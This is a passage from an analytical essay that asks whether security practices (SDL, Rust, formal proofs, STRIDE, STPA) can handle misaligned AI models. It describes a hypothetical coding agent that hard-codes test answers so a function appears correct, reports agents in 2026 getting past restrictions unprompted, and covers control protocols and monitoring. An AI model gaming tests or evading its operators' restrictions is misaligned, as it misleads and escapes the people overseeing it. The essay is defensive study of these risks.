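One critic replied that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system may reason about how to counter the people securing it, as an intelligent model would. Pope answered that the model might do this, but the mathematics of training does not. The critic accepted this, but described training as a search for any program that scores well on the given data. The critic argued that most combinations of data and scoring rule would produce something the developers did not want, so developers need a security engineer's suspicion when choosing both. Pope was more optimistic, citing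 evidence that models trained on large amounts of text become more likely to generalize as people intend and less likely to rely on shortcuts in a small set of examples.

The coin experiment gives some support to both Pope and the critic. Nothing in training counteracted the change when the researchers varied the coin's position, but the agent had learned the wrong goal without any opponent. Pope and the critic mainly disagree about how many training setups lead to wrong goals, and an experiment in a video game cannot settle that question for large models.

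Pope conceded that if developers had already created a misaligned model, it would be reasoning against them and a security mindset would be appropriate. He did not think this possibility made training today a struggle against an adversary. He argued that developers should aim to avoid creating hostile systems at all, and noted that Yudkowsky shares this aim but thinks it much harder to achieve.

For a company, this concession matters more than Pope suggests. A company that has just trained a capable model usually does not know whether the model is misaligned, so it would have to take security precautions with every such model until it found out. In 2023, Pope could also point out that ChatGPT's users, not ChatGPT itself, were trying to break its rules. But in the incidents of 2026, agents got past restrictions without a user asking them to.

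### The model as an insider

Security engineers have long planned for malicious employees as well as outsiders. Booth and colleagues call for protecting development systems from "internal and external threats". Two of the six threats in STRIDE, repudiation (denying having done something) and elevation of privilege (gaining access one should not have), apply to employees as readily as to outsiders. Security teams already handle people with legitimate access and unknown intentions by limiting what each person can reach, requiring a second person's approval for risky changes, and keeping logs that the person cannot alter. They can apply the same controls to an AI agent.

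Vetting carries over less well. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes a "background check" on models for US defense and intelligence agencies. Evaluators would look for signs of unreliability, such as lying or deliberate underperformance. Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. Employers cannot get such a guarantee about people either, but they can judge a person on a record that comes mostly from ordinary life. Much of a model's record comes from tests, and it may be misleading if the model could tell it was being tested.

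Deterrence is also weaker, because a model may have no reason to fear dismissal or prison. A second approval helps only if the two reviewers are unlikely to make the same mistake or share a motive. If each reviewer would approve 1 percent of harmful changes and their errors are independent, both would approve only 0.01 percent. If the reviewers are copies of one model and fail in the same cases, both would still approve 1 percent.

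An agent can also be dangerous without any motive like disloyalty, because it may behave inconsistently. Princeton researchers made this point to NIST in *RFC AI Agent Security*. They found that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produced different outcomes.

In other ways a model is easier to manage than an employee. A company can run it thousands of times in the same situation, record everything it does and go back to an earlier version. The company also trains the model, whereas an employer has little influence on the character of the people it hires. The insider comparison is useful for limiting what a model with bad aims can do, but not for preventing those aims in training, except where a human insider plants them. Pistillo and Stix include that possibility, and access controls on training can make it less likely.

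### Dividing the system

The third position follows from Pope's concession. Its supporters would treat a new model as a possible insider threat and apply security practices to the accounts, tools, networks and files around it, but they would look elsewhere for ways to give it the right goals.

In a request for information, the US agency NIST listed misaligned models as a security risk and asked where existing cybersecurity practices might not be appropriate for agents. The request mostly excluded chatbots that do not act on their own. A chatbot with a wrong goal could still harm people through bad advice, and restrictions on tools and accounts would not prevent that.

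In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. Staff can recognize such an incident without knowing the agent's goal. The agencies built on existing cybersecurity practice, but wrote that agents' autonomy and hacking ability raise new issues. The guidance is voluntary, and its publication is not evidence that the practices work.

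The line between the model and its surroundings is also less clear than this position implies, because the surroundings include the software that trains the model. If a bug in a grading program gives full marks to any code that stops early, training may teach the model to write code that stops early. An engineer who finds the bug in an ordinary code review has improved what the model learns. Secure development can therefore prevent some reward hacking, though it would not have helped with the coin agent, whose reward had no bug. A model can also affect its surroundings when it writes the software that is supposed to restrain it.

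How useful the third position is depends on how much serious harm an agent could do with only the access its job requires.

### Five disputed facts

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

1. What reduced vulnerabilities in software? If training, reviews and threat models did most of the work, AI companies can copy them. If the gains came mainly from languages and tools that rule out whole classes of flaws, the companies would need something similar for goals.
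2. How much can people foresee and specify in advance? Threat modeling and privacy by design both depend on this. Supporters of transfer need teams to identify a good share of failures before they happen, including wrong goals, while Yudkowsky expects a list of imagined failures to miss important ones.
3. Can tests find a fault that a model hides? If they can, a release review could work much as it does for software. If not, a model could pass the review because it is good at passing tests.
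4. Can developers remove a fault once they have found it? Pope's argument suggests that more training should often work, since nothing in training adapts to resist it. People who compare the model to an opponent worry that it would learn to conceal the fault.
5. Do isolation, incident response and release decisions work in practice, with the agents and commercial pressures of 2026? The third position depends most on the answer, because it relies on these measures whenever training has produced the wrong goal.

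## What reduced vulnerabilities in software

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) used training, threat models and reviews to make people look for flaws. It also prevented some mistakes by banning the functions behind many buffer overruns. Either the search for flaws or the bans could explain why Microsoft's later products had fewer known vulnerabilities.

### Microsoft's before-and-after counts

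Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through large parts of the SDL. In November 2005, Microsoft (2005) reported that the system had 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. A month later, Microsoft (2005) reported a total of 49 vulnerabilities over the first two and a half years, against 84 for the previous version. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, compared security bulletins, the notices Microsoft publishes with its fixes, and reported 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003.

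Windows Vista followed in November 2006. A year later Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft, compared Vista's first year with that of Windows XP, which predates the SDL. Wilson presented the figures in *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, a post on a Microsoft blog, and credited both the SDL and "defense in depth", which means layering protections so that a single failure does not expose everything.

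| Comparison | Older product | Newer product | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP and Vista, first year: vulnerabilities fixed | 68 | 36 | 47% |
| XP and Vista, first year: known but not fixed | 54 | 30 | 44% |
| XP and Vista, first year: total | 122 | 66 | 46% |
| XP and Vista, first year: days with updates | 26 | 9 | 65% |
| Windows 2000 and Server 2003: critical or important vulnerabilities, first year | not given | not given | 63% |
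| Windows 2000 and Server 2003: security bulletins | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Server 2003 and its predecessor: vulnerabilities, first two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% |

Computerworld gave XP's total as 129 instead of 122, which would make the reduction 49 percent. With either total, Vista had about half as many known flaws as XP. At the end of the year, Microsoft had left almost the same share of known flaws unfixed in both systems (45 percent for Vista, 44 percent for XP), so the improvement came from having fewer known flaws, not from fixing a larger share of them.

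Server 2003's advantage looks smaller over two and a half years than over one, but only the first-year figure is limited to serious flaws. We can't tell from the published numbers whether the advantage shrank with time or the SDL prevented serious flaws better than minor ones.

### Why the counts do not isolate the process

There was no control group, because Microsoft did not build a version of Windows Vista without the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Microsoft also counted the vulnerabilities itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Naraine noted at the time that Michael Howard, one of the SDL's main designers, was careful to avoid conclusive claims.

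The drop in update days is the weakest evidence in the table. Wilson attributed it partly to Microsoft's move to a monthly release schedule. That move alone would have cut update days from 26 to about 12 a year, even if Microsoft's products had as many flaws as before. Only the further drop from 12 to 9 needs another explanation.

The vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people looked. A first-year count is the number of flaws in a product multiplied by the share that people find that year. Vista's count was 66, or 54 percent of XP's 122. If people found the same share of flaws in both products, Vista had 46 percent fewer flaws. If they found twice the share in Vista, because many more researchers were searching by 2007, it had 73 percent fewer (0.54 / 2 = 0.27). If they found only half the share, it had 8 percent more (0.54 × 2 = 1.08). Companies were slow to switch to Vista, as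 John Pescatore of Gartner told Computerworld, and that may have made it a less attractive target.

Pescatore and Andrew Storms, research director at the security company nCircle, both questioned the value of bug counts. Pescatore thought that what attackers were targeting and how hard it was for customers to install fixes mattered more. Storms called Microsoft's comparisons of Vista with Mac OS X and Linux moot because too many other things differed. But both considered Vista an improvement on XP. They had no stake in Microsoft's figures, so their agreement is some evidence that the improvement was real, though it doesn't show what caused it.

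Even if the SDL caused the entire reduction in vulnerabilities, we could not tell from the counts which part of it was responsible, or how many flaws threat modeling found. By 2005 the process included PREfast, a static analysis tool, and SafeCRT, a library of safer replacements for common functions. Both targeted known kinds of mistakes. Howard argued that such tools "don't make products secure by themselves" and that the key was getting developers to think about security at every step. He may have been right, but Microsoft would have had to test this by comparing teams that had only the tools with teams that had only the training and reviews.

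Some of Vista's benefits did not come from having fewer flaws. Of the 23 bulletins for Vista up to January 2008, 12 stated that the flaw would do less damage if the user was not running as an administrator. Vista made it easier to work without administrator rights, which is least privilege applied to people. Wilson also reported 60 percent fewer malware infections on Vista than on an updated version of XP in the first half of 2007. Infections are closer to what Pescatore wanted Microsoft to measure. However, users who had just bought a new operating system may have differed from the rest. These figures give some support to the case for limiting a misaligned model's potential damage without first finding out what is wrong with it.

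### Android's move to Rust

Google's Android operating system offers better evidence on removing a class of vulnerabilities. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which let programmers manage memory directly, and this makes memory errors such as buffer overruns possible. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in languages that prevent these errors, including Rust, which gives programmers about as much control as C++.

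Memory errors accounted for 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024, according to Google. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share fell below 20 percent in 2025.

The fall in memory errors' share of Android vulnerabilities is more informative than a fall in total vulnerabilities would be. If Android's developers had only become more careful, all kinds of flaws should have declined together, leaving memory errors at about 76 percent. If the 24 other flaws in every 100 vulnerabilities from 2019 had stayed constant, memory errors would have had to fall from 76 to 6 to make up 20 percent of the new total. Their share could also have fallen because other flaws became more common, but Google reported that the number of memory errors was dropping too, apart from a slight rise in 2023.

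Raw totals of patched vulnerabilities would be a poor guide to security, because they can change sharply from month to month without a matching change in security. Android's updates fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 the following month (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*).

Google achieved this without replacing most of its old code, because the older a piece of code is, the fewer undiscovered flaws it tends to contain. Google models the remaining flaws as an exponential decay. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the share left after t years is

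e^(−t/λ)

Google's simulation used an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. At that rate, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14 percent, of its original flaws, so new code is about 7.4 times as flawed. Once a team stops adding memory errors, it can leave most of its old code alone and repair the flaws as people find them.

### One near-miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep also estimated how many memory errors Rust code contains. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one potential memory vulnerability, before it reached any public release:

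1 flaw / 5 million lines = 0.2 flaws per million lines

Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines. The two figures differ by a factor of 5,000, though Vander Stoep claims only "more than 1000x".

The figure of 0.2 per million lines is only a rough guess because it is based on one event. If flaws turn up independently at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.025 to 5.6, which corresponds to a rate of 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the upper end is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++, so the conclusion that Rust code has far fewer memory errors does not depend on the exact rate.

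Undiscovered flaws are a bigger worry, since people have had much less time to search the Rust code. Even if they had found only a tenth of its flaws, the rate would be 2 per million lines, which is still 500 times lower. Google's engineers also chose which components to write in Rust, and those may have been easier to get right. But many of the same engineers wrote both kinds of code at the same company, so this comparison is fairer than the one between Vista and XP.

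The near-miss occurred in "unsafe" code, where Rust's guarantees do not fully apply. Programmers mark blocks of code "unsafe" when they need to do something the language cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. These blocks make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines. At the rate for C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory errors, but the team had found only one. Vander Stoep was not sure why there were so few, but suggested it might be because reviewers pay unsafe code extra attention and many of Rust's checks still operate inside the blocks.

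The near-miss was a buffer overrun in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and an older kind of protection made it harmless. Android's memory allocator, which gives programs blocks of memory, surrounds some blocks with areas that programs may not access. The overrun reached one of these areas and crashed the program instead of silently corrupting data. Google continues to use such protections alongside Rust.

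Rust also saved the developers work. They had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Most security measures slow developers down, so companies have to enforce them. AI researchers might likewise be more willing to accept limits on what they can build if the safer method also made their work easier.

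### Why a language can remove a class

Rust's memory rules apply to every program, whether it is a photo viewer or a banking system. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that could use the memory after its owner has released it. When a program accesses an item in a list, Rust checks that the position exists. If it doesn't, the program stops instead of overwriting neighboring data.

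The compiler applies its rules each time someone builds the program, so programmers cannot skip them and reviewers don't have to notice violations. Google contrasts this with three earlier approaches: fixing flaws after discovery, making them harder to exploit, and searching for them with methods such as fuzz testing. All three improved security, but Google found them insufficient for memory errors and increasingly expensive. People kept finding vulnerabilities even in extensively fuzz-tested code, because a fuzz test tries only some of the possible inputs.

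Google used a similar approach against cross-site scripting by building the protection into the tools that programmers use. Cross-site scripting is the flaw that the security specialist elspood kept finding on the same website.

Rust does much less to prevent mistakes that depend on a program's purpose. An online shop written in Rust could still let a customer pay minus $100, because the compiler has no rule that prices must be positive. A programmer can add that rule, but someone has to think of it first. A wrongly learned goal is closer to this kind of mistake than to a buffer overrun.

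### Machine-checked proofs

In October 2026, engineers extended this kind of guarantee to a large amount of existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This process, called formal verification, used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

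The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, the code that passes its data to the library. Claude proved that for 239 of these entry points, the program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor.

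An input of that size has about 512 million bits, so there are around 2^512,000,000 possible inputs. A fuzz test can try only a negligible fraction of them. A proof covers them all, so it would rule out even the extremely rare inputs in Yudkowsky's kilobyte example.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 for each entry point. That is far more than anyone could review, but nobody needs to, because a separate program called a proof checker tests every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that the checker is small, that engineers have verified it, and that it rejects any invalid proof, no matter who wrote it.

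This makes formal verification unusually suitable for work by a model that may be misaligned. A company does not need to know whether the model was honest or competent, as long as it trusts the checker and has asked for the right theorem. People still have to choose that theorem. An image-decoding library could be proven never to crash and still return the wrong picture every time. The guarantee also does not cover inputs larger than those in the proof, or a real computer that behaves differently from the one in the mathematical model.

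### Two old flaws in PHP

Around 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both as memory bugs. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid. In the other, an error could leave PHP referring to memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

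Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). At the average lifetime in Google's simulation, only about 2 percent of flaws would survive ten years. But so much old code is in use that even 2 percent could be a lot of flaws, and AI tools are now making them much easier to look for.

A programming language's guarantees depend on the program that enforces them. PHP manages memory for web developers, but PHP itself is mostly written in C, so memory errors remained possible in its own code.

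The main delay, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure", came after a developer had noticed the problem. In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years, and the developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit flaw while fixing one of the auditors' findings. The security team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit the flaw but could not show how. It developed several possible fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, was short of people and feared choosing the wrong fix, so the work stalled and restarted over many months.

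On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported that attackers could exploit the flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The problem became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, and the fix came out ten weeks later. Under OpenBSD's rule that any crash bug is critical, the team would probably not have waited for someone to demonstrate an attack. The team has since begun to change its procedures so that a majority can decide.

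AI-assisted searching also added to the team's work. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Some of the duplicates presumably described real flaws, so more of the reports were accurate than these numbers suggest, but a person still had to decide on each one.

Fixing individual flaws in PHP did not remove the class of vulnerability they belonged to. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) traces the history back to 2004, when Stefan Esser found the first serious vulnerability involving PHP's memory limit. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported that another flaw reopened the same route of attack about a month after the October fixes.

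Many websites will also never receive the fixes. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that its developers no longer support. Whittaker had expected an immediate wave of mass hacking, which did not happen. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. Whittaker thought that giving large hosting companies the fix in advance had worked, but that luck had also helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

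### Which conditions hold for a model's goals

In both Android and the verified libraries, engineers could state the property they wanted without saying what the program was for. For example, "never use memory after releasing it" is a complete rule. Nobody can write a comparable rule for the goals of a general-purpose AI model, because whether a goal is wrong depends on what people want from the model in situations they have not yet imagined. Goals are easier to specify for toy systems such as CoinRun, where someone could define success as getting the coin in every level the game can produce.

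Engineers also had compilers that could check every case by following each piece of memory through the source code. AI developers can inspect a model's parameters just as freely, but they have no tool that can reliably identify a goal from them, and the coin agent's critic shows how misleading a partial reading can be. They mostly have to run the model and observe its behavior, which is closer to fuzz testing than to proof. If they try to train out a whole class of bad behavior, they have no comparable way to confirm that it is gone.

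Memory errors were also common and mostly survivable, so engineers could learn what thousands of them had in common before settling on better languages. Developers can study many cases of minor reward hacking in the same way, but they may not be able to do this for the failures that worry people most. Gradually improving old code also helps less with AI models, because a company that trains a new model has to examine its behavior again, including behavior it corrected in the previous model.

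What went wrong at PHP could easily happen at an AI company. Staff may notice odd behavior and suspect that it could become dangerous, but have no demonstration of harm to justify a delay. Microsoft's rules about who decides, and by what standard, would help in that situation, whatever the fault. This is the best argument for copying the process as well as the tools, though it rests on a single well-documented case.

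Rust and machine-checked proofs can also strengthen the software that enforces limits on an agent, such as a check that requires approval before the agent deletes a database. An AI model could write much of the Rust code and many of the proofs. Engineers would still have to list the forbidden actions themselves, and an agent with a wrong goal could do harm through an action that nobody thought to forbid.

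## How many failures threat modeling finds, and whether it can find a wrong goal

When engineers cannot describe a flaw precisely enough to rule it out with a safer programming language or a proof, they depend on threat modeling. Researchers have measured how well it works for ordinary software, mostly by testing Microsoft's STRIDE checklist. These studies did not cover wrongly learned goals, so it helps to work through an example.

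Suppose training rewarded a company's coding agent for passing tests, and the agent learned to do that instead of solving the task. An engineer asks it to repair a function that calculates shipping costs. The tests check twenty sample orders, so the agent writes a table of those orders and their correct prices. All the tests pass, but the function returns the wrong price for an order that isn't in the table.

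### Applying STRIDE to the coding agent

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides STRIDE into four steps. The team first draws a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system, and writes down its security assumptions. The diagram has four types of element: external entities such as users, processes that handle data, data stores, and the data flows between them.

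In the example, the engineer is an external entity. The agent and the test runner (the program that runs the tests and reports the results) are processes. The code repository and the test files are data stores. The six data flows are the engineer's request to the agent, the code passing between the agent and the repository, the code and the tests going to the test runner, and the results going to the agent and to the engineer.

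Next, the team matches each element to the threat types that can affect it. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes are open to all six types. Even this small diagram produces 38 combinations (2 for the engineer, 12 for the two processes, 6 for the two stores and 18 for the flows).

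For each combination, the team consults a threat tree, which breaks a general threat into more specific ones. Microsoft's standard book on the process has a catalogue of twelve trees. The team keeps the threats that could occur in its system and discards those that its assumptions rule out. Finally, it documents the remaining threats, for instance as "misuse cases" that describe how someone could abuse the system and how to prevent it.

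A careful team might end up with entries like these:

| Element | Threat types to consider | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Spoofing, repudiation | Someone sends the agent a task in the engineer's name; the engineer denies having approved a change |
| Coding agent | All six | The agent gains permission to change the tests; no log shows which edits it made |
| Test runner | All six | A fake test runner reports success; an endless test blocks the real one |
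| Code repository | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone changes code without permission; the source code leaks |
| Test files | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | The agent deletes a failing test; it reads answers it should not see |
| Results sent to the engineer | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Someone changes "failed" to "passed" on the way |

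Several of these entries describe things the agent might do because of its wrong goal. The company can prevent or expose some of these actions by making the test files read-only and logging every edit.

The table of twenty prices fits none of the six threat types on the checklist. The engineer asked the agent to change that function, the agent had permission to do so, and the log records the change correctly. Scandariato and colleagues define tampering as modifying resources illegitimately, so this change does not count. The six types concern who may do what, who can see what, and whether the system stays available, so none of them covers an agent that uses its permissions properly for the wrong purpose. A team could still write "the agent may only be trying to satisfy the tests" in its report, but it would have to think of that without help from the checklist.

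### What the Leuven students found and missed

Scandariato and colleagues at KU Leuven studied how much a team finds when STRIDE does apply. They observed 57 computer science students in the final year of a master's degree, over three years of the same course. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed a system for publishing digital newspapers that had no security mechanisms yet. The teams had a four-hour lab session and about ten days at home. Two security experts independently judged each of the 260 reported threats and disagreed on fewer than 4 percent.

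In the third year, four teams analyzed a version of the system with logins and access rules.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 16 |
| Average number of elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Valid threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The figure of 1.8 threats an hour falls to 0.9 when it includes the time students spent on documentation. An average team in the first two years reported 21 valid threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Most of the threats students reported were therefore valid, but they missed nearly two-thirds of those they were meant to find. The third-year results show the same pattern, though they cover only four teams, all graded by a single expert.

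Results varied widely between teams. The best team found 53 of 55 threats and the worst found 8 of 60. Half of the ten teams found a quarter or less, and without the best team the average recall would have been 0.29. The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of valid threats it found. Teams that rated the search for threats as more difficult tended to find more.

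The students generally considered STRIDE easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realize how much they had missed. A team that misses many threats may therefore feel as confident as one that finds most of them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a threat model as evidence of safety.

A team with a recall of 1.0 could still have missed threats, because the experts measured recall only against the catalogue of threat trees. They decided which entries applied to the newspaper system and counted those that a team had failed to illustrate. They also counted a threat as valid only if they could clearly relate it to an entry in a tree. Under these rules, a student who analyzed the coding agent and wrote down its wrong goal would have lowered the team's precision.

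Which version of STRIDE analysts use probably matters little here. In one version, they examine each element of a system separately, and in another they examine each interaction between elements. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students try the two and found no significant difference in precision or productivity. The experiment was too small to show that the two versions are equivalent.

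### Two teams of experts

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied professionals rather than students. Two teams of experts from the automotive industry each had six hours to analyze a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's electronic control units. One team, of three people, used ordinary STRIDE. The other, of four people including a trainee, used a variant that starts from the most valuable assets and considers only threats to those.

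The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the other team 13, but only 6 were the same. Together they found 19. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate catches, and the same calculation gives a rough idea of how many threats there were:

12 × 13 / 6 = 26

By this estimate, each team found about half of the threats, and together they found about 73 percent. The calculation assumes that the teams' findings were independent. Both teams probably tended to notice the obvious threats, in which case there were more than 26 threats and each team found a smaller share. The estimate also leaves out any threat that neither team would have thought of, even with more time.

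The team that started from assets found eight high-priority threats, and the STRIDE team found four of those eight. This fits Microsoft's later advice to start with assets when threat modeling an AI application. But there were only two teams, so the difference may have come more from the people than from the method.

The experts' entries also differed in quality. Of the 27 threats the STRIDE team wrote down, 15 described neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. One was "The phone can be hacked." An AI team could similarly write "the agent may be misaligned", which is true of almost any agent and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A useful entry would name the behavior the agent may have learned and a situation in which it would differ from the intended behavior, such as an order that is not in the tests.

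### Assumptions and follow-up

Teams also decide what not to examine. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one system, a service that generates and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and experts made five. Most of the assumptions were used to rule threats out (58 percent of the students' and 74 percent of the experts'). For example, someone who assumes that "encryption keys are stored safely" can ignore every threat that begins with a stolen key.

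Most participants stated an assumption without explaining how it affected the analysis. Only about 9 percent of the assumptions referred to an attacker, even indirectly, while over 60 percent were about what the system does. People using STRIDE therefore spend much of their time reasoning about how the system works, so they could find more faults that don't involve an attacker than its six categories suggest.

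For the coding agent, a team would probably assume that code which passes the tests does what the engineer asked. If nobody writes this assumption down, the analysis excludes the wrong goal from the start. A team that writes it down and asks what would happen if it were false has found the problem. Shostack's template for threat models has spaces for the impact of a wrong assumption and the person who will follow it up. In this example, recording assumptions is more useful than the six threat types, but it depends on someone noticing the assumption, and people often miss those they have never had reason to doubt.

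Teams then have to act on what they find. Most of the Dutch security staff whom Verreydt and colleagues interviewed left follow-up to the development team, except for some severe problems. Product owners often gave other work priority, and teams seldom returned to a threat model after finishing it. Security staff agreed that they should start early and repeat the exercise, but they had a backlog of high-risk applications and often examined systems already in use. Still, a threat model that one organization made while buying a system later prevented a ransomware attack.

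Failing to update a threat model is a particular weakness with AI. When a company replaces its coding agent with a newer model, the new model may have learned a different goal, but the data flow diagram stays the same, so the team can't tell from it that the analysis is out of date.

### Starting from the harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the version of hazard analysis that researchers have recently applied to AI. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. Many of the older methods cover accidents caused by a part breaking, and STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as its designers intended.

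*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft that is landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor reports that the craft has touched down. The computer therefore registers a landing and switches off the thrusters in mid-air, and the lander crashes. Nobody attacked the lander, and the computer responded correctly to the information it had.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the four steps of STPA in detail. Applied to the coding agent, they might go as follows.

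1. **Losses and hazards.** The team lists outcomes it cannot accept, such as customers paying wrong prices. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions are bad enough. Here, it is that code goes into use without anyone having checked independently that it performs the task.
2. **Control structure.** The team draws who controls what. The engineer gives the agent commands and the agent changes the code, while information about the results flows back up. Each controller acts on a "process model", meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls.
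3. **Unsafe control actions.** For every command, the team asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it should not, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. One unsafe case is that the engineer does not correct the agent when it has failed to do the task.
4. **Causal scenarios.** The team asks why a competent engineer would make that mistake. One answer is that the engineer sees only that the tests passed, and believes that the agent is trying to do the task.

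The fourth step leads to the wrong goal, or at least very close to it. Like the lander's computer, the engineer responds sensibly to misleading information.

### STPA at an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did a much fuller analysis of a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company. They based the company on public documents from AI developers and assumed that it already monitored its agents, restricted their access and had people review their code. They defined eight hazards and six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's own code. They used a language model to help generate about 250 causal scenarios, which they reduced to 35 general types.

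One of the types, "Feedback Measures the Wrong Dimension", closely matches the example. The controller receives accurate information about a property that usually accompanies the one that matters but differs from it. Carlucci and colleagues connect this type with an engineer who doesn't correct a model that is not completing its task as specified. The CoinRun agent's developers would have been in this position if they had looked only at how often it got the coin in the original levels.

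*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) comes even closer to identifying a wrong goal. In one scenario, the people in charge believe that training has optimized an AI system for X, but the reward was actually for X′, and no test distinguishes the two. For the coding agent, X is solving the task and X′ is passing the tests. In another scenario, the reward is right, but the system has learned to pursue something else, Y, which the tests also fail to reveal.

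Unlike STRIDE, STPA can include faults in which nobody breaks a rule, turns each hazard into a requirement, and draws attention to timing. If the hazard is unverified code, the requirement is independent verification, so the engineer might test the shipping function on orders that the agent has never seen. Timing matters if a safety team correctly decides to stop an agent but does so only after other software has started using the agent's code.

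Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for safeguards that weaken through ordinary use. An agent reads the existing code before it starts a new task, so its earlier work influences its later work. Over some months, the tests and documentation may come to reflect the agent's habits. If it tends to satisfy tests in superficial ways, it may write tests that superficial solutions can pass. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation first and then check whether the code matches it, instead of judging the code themselves. Both problems can arise without the agent trying to deceive anyone. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the method assumes the agent has no such intent, and would not suit one that deliberately worked against its safeguards.

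It is less clear how much STPA itself helps analysts find wrong goals. Barrett and colleagues drew on AI safety research to write their scenarios, which they offer as prompts for other analysts. People who have read about reward hacking can include it in almost any kind of analysis. STPA adds a general question about how the feedback could mislead someone, which might lead a newcomer to the problem. Researchers could test this by having engineers who know nothing about AI alignment analyze the coding agent, then counting how many identify the wrong goal with each method.

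### What hazard analysis cannot supply

STPA does not estimate how likely the wrong goal is. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because estimates from public information "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding". A company has no record of past catastrophes to calculate a rate from, and Carlucci and colleagues consider tests of how models are inclined to behave too immature to supply one. A company could measure how often minor failures occur, and it would need to, because an agent that takes shortcuts in one task out of 10 calls for very different precautions from one that does so in one out of 10,000.

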